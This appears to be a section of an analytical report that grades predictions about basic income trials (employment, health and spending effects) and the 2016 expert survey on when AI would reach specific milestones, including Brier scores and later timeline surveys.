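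The New Statesman reported in 2020 that Olli Kangas, who led the planning, also cited Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent estimate. The estimate was an odd match for the trial, because unemployed people's incentives to look for work matter little if machines are about to eliminate half of all jobs. Frey told the magazine that replacing existing welfare with a universal payment would make inequality worse, and that he preferred a negative income tax.

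Supporters and critics usually didn't say how big an effect they expected. "No fall in work" is still precise enough to test, but grading the critics takes some judgement because they predicted that "many people will stop working" without giving a number.

### How the trials worked

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Period | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2017–18 | 173,222 people on the same benefits |
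| Ontario | About 4,000 people on low incomes | Up to C$16,989 a year for a single person | 2017–19, cancelled | About 2,000 people |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya | Adults in 195 villages | About $22 a month, or a lump sum | From 2018, for 2 or 12 years | 100 villages |
| Stockton, California | 131 residents | $500 a month | February 2019 to January 2021 | 200 residents |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month | November 2020 to October 2023 | 2,000 people paid $50 a month |
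| Germany | 122 people | €1,200 a month | June 2021 to May 2024 | Nearly 1,600 people |

Except in Ontario, researchers chose the recipients by lottery, so later differences between the groups should come from the money or from chance. Sources differ on how many recipients some trials had. Stockton's publicity usually mentions 125, while *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) reports that 131 were enrolled. For the German trial, DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* counts 122, and UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth* gives 107.

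Finland had planned a more ambitious trial than it ran. *From idea to experiment* (Kangas, 2016) recommended including both low earners and unemployed people, testing several payment levels, and adding a concentrated local experiment to look for effects on the wider community. The tax authority said it could not change its systems in time, and the government went ahead with one payment level for unemployed people only. De Wispelaere, Halmetoja and Pulkka (2018) attribute the tight schedule mainly to the approaching 2019 election.

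Politics did more damage to Ontario's trial, which paid people in Hamilton, Thunder Bay and Lindsay. Payments fell by 50 cents for every dollar recipients earned, so the trial was a negative income tax. The Progressive Conservatives said during the 2018 election campaign that they would keep it, but after winning they announced its cancellation that July and stopped the payments in March 2019, two years early. The province never published a comparison of recipients with the control group. Researchers at McMaster University later surveyed 217 former recipients. Most said their health had improved, and most of those who had been working before the trial kept working. But the respondents were volunteers recalling a popular payment they had just lost, and the survey had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence for either side.

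### Whether people worked less

Finland's trial greatly improved the reward for taking a job. An average unemployed person in the comparison group who took full-time work at €2,000 a month, a typical wage for a cleaner, lost 65.5 per cent of it to taxes and reduced benefits. For basic income recipients the loss was 42.5 per cent. The money they gained by working therefore rose from

$$2000 \times (1-0.655) = €690 \quad\text{to}\quad 2000 \times (1-0.425) = €1150.$$

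Hardly any recipients changed how much they worked. In the first year, the comparison group worked 49 days on average and recipients worked 1.5 days more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 fewer to 5.4 more. In the second year the gap grew to 6.6 days, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But in January 2018 the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefit, which affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the basic income.

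Verho and colleagues compared the Finnish trial with a Canadian experiment that had topped up the wages of long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work. If the Finns had responded as strongly as the Canadians, employment would have risen by about 25 per cent. The first-year results rule out an increase above 11 per cent. A third of the Finnish group had only a basic education and 16 per cent had a medical condition that limited their job prospects, so many of them probably couldn't get the jobs that the trial had made more financially rewarding.

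Finland's trial barely tested whether people stop working when they receive unconditional money, though supporters often cite it as proof that they don't. Only about 8 per cent of participants had any work when it began, so few had a job to leave. The payment also roughly equalled the benefit it replaced, so recipients were no richer unless they found work. The trial does show that recipients kept taking part in training and other employment programmes once this became optional, spending only 11 per cent fewer days in them than the comparison group. One reason is that these programmes paid a supplement. Another is that many parents still had to follow the usual rules to claim extra money for their children.

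The OpenResearch study is a much better test of the critics' prediction, because the payments added about 40 per cent to an average household income of $29,900 and more than half of the recipients had jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that the payments reduced the share of recipients with a job by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, from a base of 30, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income was about $1,800 lower than it would otherwise have been, and household income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received.

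The size of the fall in employment depends on how it is measured. It was 2.3 points in recipients' survey answers and 6.6 points in state wage records, which cover only some participants and miss informal jobs. The 4.1 figure combines the two. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into informal work, so recipients may have under-reported how much they cut back on work. If so, trials that rely entirely on surveys will tend to underestimate the effect.

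### Why small trials seemed to disagree

The Stockton trial became famous because it seemed to show that free money helps people find work. In its first year, the share of recipients in full-time jobs rose from 28 to 40 per cent, while in the comparison group it rose from 32 to 37 per cent. Weeks notes in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that the recipients' increase was more than twice as large. Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) concludes that the payments led people to move from unemployment into work.

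The trial was too small to support that conclusion. If a share $p$ of people work, and the two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, chance alone will usually produce a gap of up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

With 131 recipients, 200 others and $p = 0.4$, the margin of error is 11 percentage points. The recipients' advantage in Stockton was 7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for who was already working would narrow the margin, but a trial of this size would still be too small to reliably detect an effect as large as OpenResearch's.

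Germany's trial has the same problem. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that recipients neither withdrew from the labour market nor significantly reduced their hours. But even if nine in ten of them would have worked anyway, the formula gives a margin of between five and six points, so the German result is compatible with a fall like the one in Texas and Illinois. Bernard, Bohmann and colleagues also found a small, statistically insignificant shift to part-time work. If the shift was real, it would have cost the German government about 7.5 per cent of the payments in lost revenue.

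*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, the payments raised the share employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which seems to contradict OpenResearch. But only four of those pilots paid 500 people or more, and the average across all 30 gives little guidance if most are as imprecise as Stockton's.

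Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) went further and concluded that cash strengthens employment, because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes it reviewed. It drew on randomised trials, but also on weaker designs and participants' own accounts. The OpenResearch data show that looking only at recipients can mislead. The share of recipients who said they had a job rose from 58 per cent at the start to about 72 per cent during the trial, but in the comparison group, which received $50 a month, it rose from 59 to 74 per cent. Employment was recovering from the pandemic, and many American pilots ran during the same recovery.

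### What economists forecast for OpenResearch

Vivalt and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the results of their study. Forty-three economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network, answered the questions about employment. So did more than 90 users of the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of research findings. These seem to be the only numerical forecasts made before the results of any trial covered here. The table compares the median forecasts with the effects at the end of the study, which differ a little from the averages given above.

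| Effect of $1,000 a month | Economists | Platform users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share employed, in surveys | −0.5 points | −0.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Hours worked per week | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Yearly wages, in official records | −$700 | $0 | −$2,700 |
| Hourly wage | +$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.20 |
| Share looking for work | −2.8 points | Not asked | +7.0 points |
| Share enrolled in post-secondary education | +2.9 points | +3.5 points | +0.2 points |

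The typical economist correctly expected a small fall in work but underestimated its size. Vivalt and colleagues call the labour supply forecasts fairly accurate. That is reasonable for hours but generous for wages, where the median forecast was about a quarter of the actual fall. The economists' forecasts of the benefits were less accurate. Like supporters of basic income, they expected recipients to hold out for better-paid jobs and enrol in courses, but neither happened to any measurable extent.

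They also expected recipients to look for work less, but more of them searched, probably because fewer had jobs and the payments were nearing their end. Individual forecasts varied widely, so although the median forecast was reasonably accurate on work, a policymaker who had asked one economist at random could have got a very different answer. Only 17 per cent of the economists the team emailed completed any part of the survey.

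### Health and wellbeing

OpenResearch recipients were happier in the first year, but the difference had mostly gone by the second. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and food security (reliable access to enough food). Recipients used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more, but their physical health did not improve, by their own account or in clinical tests. The study was large enough to rule out even small improvements on many measures.

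Trial length therefore matters a lot. If OpenResearch had ended its trial after twelve months, the trial would have looked like a clear success for wellbeing. Stockton's recipients also had better psychological health and steadier incomes in the first year, before the pandemic disrupted the trial.

In Germany, by contrast, Bohmann and colleagues found significant improvements in mental health and life satisfaction over a three-year trial. The German recipients were single adults on low to middle incomes, chosen from more than two million applicants. They may have had fewer of the problems that $1,000 a month did not solve in Texas and Illinois. People in both the recipient and comparison groups also knew whether they had been chosen to receive money in a famous experiment, which could have affected how they answered questions about their happiness.

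Finland's recipients also reported higher life satisfaction and less trouble with bureaucracy. But the researchers conducted the phone survey only towards the end of the trial, and only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group responded. If contented recipients were more likely to respond, the survey would exaggerate the benefit.

### Spending, training and new businesses

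OpenResearch recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the comparison group. The largest part, $133, went on everyday goods and services, a category that includes groceries, petrol, entertainment and alcohol. Mureithi (2026) writes in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that more than half of the extra spending was on essentials such as food, housing and transport.

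Recipients reported spending about 30 cents of each extra dollar, and their households gave up 28 cents by earning less. They saved almost nothing, which leaves more than 40 cents unexplained. People usually forget many purchases when they answer surveys, so Vivalt and colleagues think most of the missing money was ordinary spending. The data can't rule out that some of it went on things people preferred not to mention.

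Recipients often shared the money. In Germany, they gave nearly 8 per cent of it to charity or to friends and family. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes a young mother in California who joined a Google-funded pilot paying about $1,300 a month for a year. Within three months, she was also helping her mother and sister. Trials that survey only the recipient will miss some of these benefits.

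The predicted wave of new businesses did not appear in the United States. OpenResearch recipients were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks, but they weren't measurably more likely to start one. The data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. Recipients in their twenties may have studied a little more, though the difference could be due to chance. The German trial also found a small increase in training. Supporters had hoped that longer job searches would lead to better jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues checked 35 measures of job quality, from pay to how fairly supervisors treated people, and found no improvement.

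### Why the results differ between countries and groups

The Kenyan results were much closer to what supporters expected. In an earlier experiment, the charity GiveDirectly gave poor rural households at least $404, adjusted for local prices. Nine months after the payments began, they consumed $193 worth of goods a month, compared with $158 for similar households without the money. They also had more reliable access to food and greater wellbeing. In the larger trial that began in 2018, researchers found no overall fall in work after about two years. People moved from working for wages to running their own small businesses, especially if they had received a lump sum or expected payments for twelve years.

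This is probably because many Kenyan villagers could have put a few hundred dollars to profitable use, such as stocking a shop, but had no way to borrow it. The cash therefore raised what they could earn by working. A few hundred dollars rarely does this in Dallas or Berlin, where most people work for an employer and a viable business costs far more to set up. Rich countries also have safety nets, however patchy, so extra cash is less likely to keep someone from going hungry.

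Within rich countries, the effect on work depends largely on whether recipients have a job to give up. The Finnish recipients were unemployed and could hardly work less, but Americans with jobs could. Most of the fall in work among Americans came from people not having a job at all, probably because low-paid work rarely lets people choose their hours. The size of the payment may matter too. Vivalt and colleagues cite two American trials that paid $333 and $400 a month and found no effect on employment, and one in Compton, California, that paid about $450 and found a moderate fall in income from other sources.

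Within the OpenResearch trial, work fell more in Texas than in Illinois. Texas has less generous benefits, and its job market was growing faster, so people may have felt safer leaving a job they disliked. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and two states are too few to identify the cause.

### Verdicts

| Prediction | Made by | Rich countries | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall in work | Supporters | Failed | Met so far |
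| Many people stop working | Critics | Failed | Failed so far |
| More unemployed people find work | Finland's government | Failed | Not tested |
| Better physical health | Supporters | Failed | Unscorable |
| Greater wellbeing | Supporters | Met at first, but lasting only in Germany | Met |
| More new businesses | Supporters | Failed | Met |
| Better jobs | Supporters | Failed | Unscorable |

The rich-country verdicts on work rely heavily on OpenResearch because it was the only large trial that gave extra money to people with jobs. Critics were right that some recipients would work less, but only about four in every hundred people who received $12,000 a year were without a job because of the money, which is hard to call many. There is also little evidence that recipients wasted the money, though gaps in the spending data make the question impossible to settle.

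The prediction for Finland counts as failed based on the trial's first year, the only one in which the basic income was the main difference between the groups. A reader who credits the whole second-year gain to the basic income could count it as met, but that assumes the government's benefit reform had no effect.

### What no trial can show

Recipients in every rich-country trial were told when the money would stop, and they might have responded differently to a permanent income. Someone who expects a payment for life might leave a career that they would keep during a three-year trial, but a temporary payment might encourage people to take time off while they can. In the standard economic model, people who receive money for three years should save about 90 per cent of it. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial saved almost none and treated the payments like ordinary income, so their behaviour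 may be a better guide to a permanent scheme than the model suggests. The best evidence will come from the Kenyan villages with twelve-year payments, which run until about 2030.

Donors or existing budgets paid for the trials, so no recipient had to pay higher taxes to fund them. A national scheme would raise taxes on most workers. For the United States, the previous section roughly estimated the extra tax at about 21 cents on each dollar of income. Verho and colleagues note that Finland's trial improved the incentive to work by more than any realistic national policy could, and still had little effect. Taxes also affect support for a basic income. In a 2015 survey that Kangas presented in London, 86 per cent of the Finnish Left Alliance's supporters favoured one. When the question included an amount and the tax rate needed to fund it, support fell to between 41 and 47 per cent.

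A trial that pays 1,000 people across 19 counties is too small to change rents or wages. If everyone in a city received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents, and employers might have to pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. Altman acknowledged in 2016 that his proposed study wouldn't cover effects on the cost of living. A local experiment proposed in Finland could have measured some of these effects, but the government didn't fund it. In another Kenyan experiment, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 households in one region, and prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. That result is reassuring for rural areas with idle workers and half-empty shops, but it is little help in predicting housing costs in San Francisco.

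The trials also took place in economies where most people who wanted a job could find one. They measured how many people choose to work a little less, but after large-scale automation the main concern would be how people live when nobody will hire them. Frey told the New Statesman that many people value work for its own sake, and if he is right, cash would replace only part of what they lose with a job. Finland's trial came closest to testing this because its recipients were unemployed, but the country still had jobs, and too few recipients answered the wellbeing survey. To learn more, researchers would need to pay people whose occupation had collapsed and follow them for years. The Google-funded pilots in California attracted attention in 2026 because of fears about AI, but the mother Marketplace described was caring for a toddler and studying at a community college, and there is no suggestion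 that AI had taken her job.

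## The 2016 expert survey on when AI would reach set milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The researchers gave probabilities for when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and for when it would do everything that human workers do.

### How the survey worked

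Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) answered in May and June 2016. They left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Respondents were slightly less senior than a random sample of those who didn't reply, with 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1. Seniority did not predict the dates people gave for human-level AI, so the difference probably mattered little.

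Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people judged each one. They estimated when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to.

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching a milestone to hit 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The wording should make no difference, because someone who answers "ten years" for a 50 per cent chance should also answer "50 per cent" for ten years.

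Three answers give three points on a curve of probability against time. To fill in the rest, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100 per cent:

$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)}\int_0^{t/\theta_i} u^{k_i-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

Here $t$ is the number of years after 2016, $k_i$ sets the shape of person $i$'s curve, and $\theta_i$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time. ($\Gamma(k_i)$ only scales the curve so that it ends at 100 per cent.) A computer picked the values that brought each curve closest to the person's three points. Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves of all $N$ respondents,

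$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t),$$

and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. If one researcher gives 90 per cent for 2040 and another gives 10 per cent, the average is an even chance, which neither of them believes. The disagreement was in fact large. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74.

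### Two dates for nearly the same event

The survey had two questions about human-level AI. Most respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The others were asked about full automation of labour, reached when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

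On the average curve, HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061, while full automation reached an even chance only after 122 years, in the late 2130s. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

The raw answers are even further apart. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that, among respondents asked about fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10 per cent, while the median chance of full automation was 0.01 per cent. The two figures come from different random samples of the same profession.

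The most likely cause is that people asked about full automation had already estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

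The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions also produced inconsistent answers. Half of the sample said the chance of HLMI would reach 50 per cent in 40 years, while the other half put the chance within 40 years at 30 per cent. For AI writing a school essay that would get high grades, one half gave a 50 per cent chance by 2023 and the other gave a 25 per cent chance by 2026. AI was writing such essays in 2023, so the experts' forecast looks accurate or too slow depending on how the question was worded.

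Different people answered each version, but the samples were random, so their real views must have been similar on average. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot, as people often do in opinion polls. A third of the respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, which fits this explanation. The date of 2061 therefore depends partly on how Grace and colleagues asked the question.

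### Levermore's scoring in 2023

The milestones are easier to grade because the experts expected some of them within a few years. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked all 32 in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Levermore allowed a laboratory a year to achieve a milestone once it was "feasible", so he tested what the experts had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers because none of the years in the fixed-years questions had arrived.

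He first estimated how many milestones the experts had expected. Reading a rough probability off the median answers for each one, he got

$$4(0.05)+14(0.15)+6(0.30)+5(0.55)+2(0.80)+1(0.90) \approx 9.$$

He then judged that ten had happened, including human-level transcription, simple Python programming and championship-level poker. He was 90 per cent confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

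To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the experts had been asked about. If they gave 10 per cent for three years and 50 per cent for ten, he counted the forecast as 10 per cent. (He rounded the few lower ones up to 10.) His published judgements allow anyone to repeat the sum:

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Happened | Total squared error |
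|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. For comparison, Levermore recalculated the score as if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, which gave 0.26, and as if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner, which gave 0.29. He concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job".

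He first published the score as 0.19, but it changed within days because readers persuaded him to reverse two judgements. He decided that AI had not beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II, and that AI could explain a program's moves in a game. The StarCraft forecast was 50 per cent, which adds the same amount to the score whether or not the event happens, so the whole change came from the milestone on explaining moves. With only 32 questions, one debatable judgement can move the result by 0.025, about half the gap between the experts' score and the later forecasts' score.

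### Is 0.21 a good score?

A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50 per cent to everything. Levermore argued that an uninformed forecaster would do worse than 0.25 here, because the experts' forecasts were mostly 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and picking among those at random would score 0.36 on average.

This is correct, but random guessing is easy to beat. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and so gave each of the 32 a 31 per cent chance, would also have scored 0.21. The comparison is unfair to the experts, because nobody knew the total in 2016, but it shows that their judgements about individual milestones added little to a good guess about the overall pace.

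The experts did know something about the order in which milestones would be reached. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once, the score rose to 0.31, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The experts lost most of this advantage by being too confident that things would not happen, since a quarter of the milestones in the 10 per cent row did. Rounding can't explain the mediocre score, though Levermore thought his had made the experts look worse than they were. Drawing straight lines between the stated points and reading off the probability at five and a half years gives a score of 0.22.

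Alexander graded the same list and was at first more impressed. By his count the experts had dated six milestones too early and six too late, which is what an unbiased group should do. He changed his mind when he looked at a summer 2022 repeat of the survey, which used the same questions and a similar sample.

The 2022 panel expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. The panel also expected five of the milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT met all five about three months later. The panel's dates were too late for all nine milestones that had happened by 2023.

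Alexander thinks people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "five to ten years" for something that seems hard but not impossible, whatever year it is. If they did this consistently, every date would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022, but the median slip was three. "Five to ten years" happened to be about right for many language tasks in 2016 but not in 2022. This doesn't prove that the earlier success was luck, but a group that understood the pace of its own field should not have done so much worse six years later.

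### Re-scoring the list in December 2026

The first of the fixed years arrived in mid-2026, so we can now also grade the respondents whom Levermore had to leave out. Because they gave the chance of reaching each milestone within ten years, grading them requires no rounding or interpolation. Their median answers add up to 12.9 expected milestones.

The table keeps the 2023 judgements unless a later result clearly changes them. Where Levermore and Alexander disagreed about the essay, it follows Alexander.

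| Status at the ten-year mark | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Met (13) | Grouping unfamiliar images; video from a new angle; transcription; sorting long lists; simple Python code; three kinds of question answering; school essay; explaining game moves; poker; translation at the level of an untrained bilingual; Putnam competition |
| Unclear (6) | Telephone banking; recognising an object from one picture; reading aloud like a voice actor; a convincing Taylor Swift song; a Top 40 song; beating professional testers at all Atari games |
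| Unmet in 2023, with no clear result since (13) | Angry Birds; StarCraft II; Atari after 20 minutes' practice; an unfamiliar game after 10 minutes; Go with a human amount of practice; laundry; Lego; 5-kilometre race; learning a language from subtitles; deciphering a new language; laws of a virtual world; bestselling novel; publishable theorems, as worded |

Over ten years, the respondents' forecasts were no more accurate than giving every milestone a 50 per cent chance, which would produce a Brier score of 0.25. Their score was 0.25 if the unclear milestones count as unmet, and 0.28 if they count as met. They were roughly right about how many milestones AI would meet, with 12.9 expected and 13 clearly met, but wrong about which ones. With unclear milestones counted as unmet, two forecasts account for over a fifth of the total error: Angry Birds, a mobile game in which players knock down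 towers with a catapult (90 per cent, unmet), and the Putnam (5 per cent, met).

The word "feasible" makes the scoring less certain. If a leading laboratory could have won at Angry Birds and StarCraft within a year of trying, those two milestones count as successes and the stricter score improves to 0.21. A laboratory also has until mid-2027 to do anything that was feasible in mid-2026, so a few milestones could still change status.

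### The mathematics milestones

The experts expected three milestones much later than the rest. The table gives the year by which each had a 50% chance of being reached, first on the combined curve for both halves of the sample and then in the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question.

| Milestone | 2016 survey, combined | 2016 survey, median answer | 2022 survey, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
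| Publishable theorems | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 |
| Putnam competition | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 |

The experts' date for AI to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" was about 25 years too late. The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, with problems so hard that the median mark is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The solutions had been public for months, but results on new problems make it unlikely that the model had merely memorised them. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, several AI systems got full marks, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). A year earlier the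 best systems had reached gold-medal standard but failed the hardest problem.

The theorem milestone is more demanding. It required AI to prove theorems good enough for the leading mathematics journals of 2016, to do so "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems itself. It therefore covers the quality of the proofs, how often AI finds them, how much people help, and who chooses the theorems.

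AI has produced work well beyond what the experts were asked about. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both are among the seven problems on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

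AI also seems to be proving new results regularly. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal checkers verified.

The evidence for autonomy is weaker. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude also didn't generate the theorem, which Riemann had proposed 167 years earlier. Nor is the proof publishable in the ordinary sense. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

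In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence put the chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal from scratch that year at about 20 per cent. By August it considered that milestone passed "in spirit", but other people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper. If writing is the main obstacle left, the full milestone will probably be reached well before 2059.

Surveyed experts made the same mistake in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI solved the most famous such problem three years later, and no novel known to be by AI has yet made the *New York Times* bestseller list. A likely reason is that the experts ranked tasks by how hard people find them. But a model can practise on millions of mathematical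 problems and learn from each success because a computer can check proofs automatically, whereas no program can check whether a novel is good.

### Milestones forecast too early

The experts were most confident about Angry Birds. Their median answers gave AI an even chance of outplaying people by 2020 and a 90 per cent chance by 2022, but in 2023 people could still beat the best programs. The most likely explanation is that nobody with a large budget tried. Laboratories had moved on to language models, and a researcher would have had trouble justifying a year spent on a mobile game. Respondents were told to ignore what laboratories would choose to do, but their forecasts can only be scored against what laboratories did.

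The StarCraft II forecast was a closer miss. The experts gave an even chance that, by about 2022, AI would beat the best players at least half the time using only video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players in 2019, but it did not consistently beat the best, and it received game data in a form human players don't get. DeepMind then stopped work on it.

The experts expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as an average shop employee by about 2022. By 2025 several companies had shown robots folding towels and shirts, though more slowly than a person. Lack of interest is not a good explanation for the delay, since many companies would like to sell such a robot. The experts also gave too early a date for assembling any Lego set. Both tasks need dexterity, which is still a barrier to automation.

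Whether the Atari milestone has been met depends on which games count. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games that researchers normally use, five years earlier than the experts predicted. Levermore and Alexander both marked the milestone unmet in 2023, which is defensible because the description says "all Atari games" and there are hundreds.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, avoided this problem when he published his own probabilities for 2016 and 2017 and graded them afterwards. One of his forecasts was for the best median score on the standard Atari games, which he estimated by extending the trend in published results. A forecast like this uses a number that researchers already report, and it can be checked within a year or so. It is also easier than the experts' task, because a trend that has lasted three years will often last a fourth, and nobody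 in 2016 had a trend line for writing essays. Because Brundage graded his own forecasts, his record is better evidence that individuals can make gradable forecasts than of how accurate his were.

### How the date for human-level AI has moved

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked experts a similar question in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The definition in that survey was easier to meet, because a machine had to carry out only most human professions, at least as well as a typical person. That probably explains why the 2016 experts gave a later date despite several years of rapid progress.

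| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 (easier definition) | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

For six years the HLMI date hardly moved. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey from 2019, found no significant change, although people who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out during those months. The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers, so the new sample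 does not explain the change.

In 2023 the wording of the question still affected forecasts more than the news did. Respondents asked about fixed probabilities expected HLMI in 17 years, and those asked about fixed years expected it in 34, a bigger gap than the fall in the forecast since 2022. The gap of roughly 70 years between HLMI and full automation also remained. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends giving a range instead of a single year. Pooled answers to the HLMI and full-automation questions gave a 20 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

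The newest comparable figures come from a different panel, surveyed in April and May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. After including the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen by 2100, the date by which it has an even chance of happening is roughly 2057.

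AGI in this sense does not have to include robots or cost less than people, so one would expect it well before HLMI. Yet the date is later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious, and the question depends on what panellists will agree about, which could lag behind what AI can do. But the panel also seems to have underestimated short-term progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours in a test.

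### Verdicts

The dates are those on which the combined curve for 2016 reached an even chance.

| Milestone | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met |
| High-school essay | 2026 | Met |
| Angry Birds | 2019 | Failed |
| StarCraft II | 2022 | Failed |
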